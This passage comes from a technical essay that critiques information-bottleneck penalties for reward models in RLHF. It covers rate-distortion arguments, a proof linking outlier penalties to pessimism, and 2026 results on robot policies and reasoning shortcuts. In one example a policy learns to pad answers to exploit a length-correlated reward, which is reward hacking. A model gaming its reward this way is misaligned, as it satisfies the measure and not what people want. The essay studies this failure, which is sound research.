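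Another version of the argument uses description length. The KL is the average number of extra nats needed to send Z to someone who knows only the prior, so the loss is the number of nats needed to send the labels by way of Z. At a weight of 1, this never takes fewer nats than sending the labels directly, and a receiver who already has the text needs only the rule for computing the score, not Z.

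Penalizing the rule's description length gives a different answer in the length example. Knowing quality saves 0.042 bits per comparison, or about 4,200 bits over 100,000 comparisons, so a quality detector is worth including if its description is shorter than that. This approach counts the description once for the whole dataset, whereas a penalty on I(X;Z) applies to every response. The I(X;Z) penalty also assigns 1 bit each to length and quality, though counting words is a far simpler computation than judging an answer.

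### Limited capacity

*Rate-distortion theory* is the branch of information theory that studies how accurately a message can be sent through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. Leibfried and Grau-Moya justify their limit on I(S;A) by treating an agent as such a channel, from states to actions. They note that economists use the same mathematics, under the name "rational inattention", to describe people who can't attend to everything.

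The argument needs a real limit on capacity and a measure of damage. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, shows what it can deliver when both are available. He compresses states and actions into a smaller problem and proves that the error in estimated future reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error is the cost of the simplification. His rule is to start coarse and refine the abstraction once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. In small tabular problems, this gave near-optimal results with much less information about states and actions.

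His measure of damage, however, includes the difference in reward between the pairs that the compression merges. That difference isn't available during reward learning, because the reward is still unknown. The bottleneck instead measures damage by lost accuracy in predicting the labels. In the length example, merging good answers with bad ones loses only 0.042 bits, however much the difference matters to the people who will read them.

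A reward model built on a large language model lacks data but isn't obviously short of capacity, so a defender of the objective could treat the number of comparisons as the real limit. That seems to favour a penalty that relaxes as data accumulate, much as Rosas's abstraction becomes finer, over one with a fixed β.

### Is the outlier penalty a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues defend IBL, their penalty on latent outliers, with a proof that it is equivalent to pessimism. A pessimistic policy maximises the lowest reward that is consistent with the evidence, so it avoids responses that the comparisons say little about. The proof has five steps:

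1. Assume that the reward is linear in the latent, r = θᵀz, and that the encoder is fixed.
2. Estimate θ from the comparisons. The true θ then lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in directions where the two responses in a pair often differ.
3. Replace the covariance of those differences with the covariance of the reference policy's latents. The first is twice the second if the two responses are independent draws from the reference policy and the latents average zero.
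4. For each response, find the lowest reward in the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is the estimated reward minus a constant times a Mahalanobis distance from zero.
5. Measure the distance from the reference mean μ instead, and make the constant a tunable coefficient λ.

The seemingly arbitrary last step is easy to repair. Comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so it makes sense to be pessimistic about a response's advantage over an average reference response. Doing so gives the distance from μ directly.

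Other steps are harder to defend. InfoRM's reward head is nonlinear, and its encoder learns from the same comparisons. The two responses in a pair aren't independent, because they answer the same prompt. If the prompt accounts for three quarters of the variance in one coordinate, that part cancels when one response is subtracted from the other. The ellipsoid is then twice as wide in that direction as the proof assumes, and the penalty should be twice as large.

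The main experiments don't fit the third step either. The reference policies were fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, while the reward models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons of responses generated by other models. Miao and colleagues argue that preference data typically come from the reference policy, which was true of their 2024 simulation.

The fourth step of the proof changes the objective. Ordinary pessimism uses the single θ that minimises the policy's average reward. The proof allows a different worst θ for each response, which can lower the value but never raise it. Suppose a policy's latents are +3 half the time and −3 otherwise. No single θ gives both a low reward, so ordinary pessimism applies no penalty, but IBL penalises every response. IBL is therefore a lower bound on the pessimistic objective and not equivalent to it.

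The proof also implies that λ should shrink as comparisons accumulate. Its covariance matrix is a sum over comparisons, so four times as many should halve the penalty if the other constants stay the same. The proof requires that a true θ exist, meaning that some weighting of the features in Z gives the true reward. If the bottleneck has removed information about quality from Z, no such weighting exists, and even the worst case in the ellipsoid may be too optimistic.

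The proof makes the shape of IBL's penalty reasonable. The experimental results are a better reason to use it.

### Compression without noise

Much of the interest in bottlenecks came from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who claimed in 2017 that ordinary networks first fit their data and then compress it, and that the compression explains why they generalise. Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They found that the compression depended on activation functions that flatten out at extreme values, and that networks with the common ReLU activation could generalise well without it. This removes one reason to expect an explicit penalty to be essential, though it doesn't refute the penalty, which imposes compression whether or not it would occur naturally.

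Mutual information is awkward to measure in a deterministic network. If every distinct text produces a distinct list of activations, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the text, regardless of how the network arranges those activations. With continuous inputs and some activation functions, I(X;Z) is infinite. InfoRM avoids these problems by adding noise, so the information it penalises depends on the noise as well as on what the network has learned.

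Kolchinsky and colleagues found a separate problem in 2019, which arises when the input fully determines the label. In the prime-number example with an annotator who never errs, storing only whether the answer is correct scores 1 − β, and no other representation scores higher for any β between 0 and 1. Changing β within that range therefore doesn't change the best representation. They showed that squaring the information term restores intermediate solutions. Human labels are noisy enough to avoid the exact problem, but labels from a language model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair could come close to it.

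### When the policy changes the data

All of these information terms are averages over the training distribution, and reinforcement learning is meant to shift the policy's responses away from it. In the length example, the longer response is also the better one in 59% of training pairs, so a length-only reward is somewhat useful at first. When the policy learns to pad good and bad answers alike, the figure falls to 50%, but the values of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) measured during training stay the same. The generalisation bounds don't cover this shift because they assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

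The problem is worst when two features always occur together in training. If the better response were always the longer one, length and quality would be indistinguishable in the data, and the objective would score them equally. The difference would show only once a policy began to exploit it. A penalty can break ties between rewards that fit the feedback equally well, but it favors the reward that stores less information, which is not necessarily the one that matches what people want. Doing better requires information from outside the labels. DIR uses the name of the biased attribute, and interaction-grounded learning uses an assumption about what causes a reaction.

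### Two tests from 2026

In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of bottleneck in a robot policy that imitates demonstrations. The policy's image encoder produces 256 *tokens*, or lists of features, per camera. One version of the policy uses all 256, while another passes on only 48, which it computes with the help of the written instruction. They trained each version with and without a KL penalty on the tokens. The table shows the percentage of successful trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and on its Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't reveal what to do.

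| Version | All tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 83.2 | 55.8 |
| All tokens, KL penalty | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| 48 tokens | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| 48 tokens, KL penalty | 75.9 | 33.0 |

The hard limit helped, but the KL penalty hurt even at a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁸. Chen and colleagues explain that the penalty pulls every token towards the same prior, regardless of the instruction. When they swapped the instruction and kept the image, the 48 tokens changed by 49.7% without the penalty and 13.6% with it.

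This result casts more doubt on the usual implementation than on the principle. An ideal bottleneck with such a small weight should keep any detail that helps predict the right action. The 48 tokens can also hold an enormous number of bits, so their advantage probably comes from keeping the right details rather than from storing little information. The policies came from a single training seed, and none was a reward model.

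In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study language models rewarded only for correct final answers and present what they call an information-theoretic bound on reasoning shortcuts. Their first theorem assumes that the shortcut already contains everything the proper reasoning would add about the reward, and that training prefers features that are easier to learn. The conclusion, that the model may represent the shortcut and nothing more about the reasoning, nearly restates these assumptions. They call their bottleneck objective a conceptual surrogate, and the proof doesn't use it. Their second theorem gives a minimum error on unfamiliar problems, but it assumes that the model relies on the shortcut and that the shortcut fails on a given share of those problems. Neither theorem justifies an information penalty or shows where one fails. The length example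 needs weaker assumptions, because there the penalty discards information about quality even though quality still adds information about the label.

Their experiment is more informative. They changed the rules of 472 mathematics problems, for instance by putting addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on final answers scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. When trained with feedback on each step of the reasoning, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Feedback that distinguishes sound reasoning from a shortcut produced the improvement without an information penalty.
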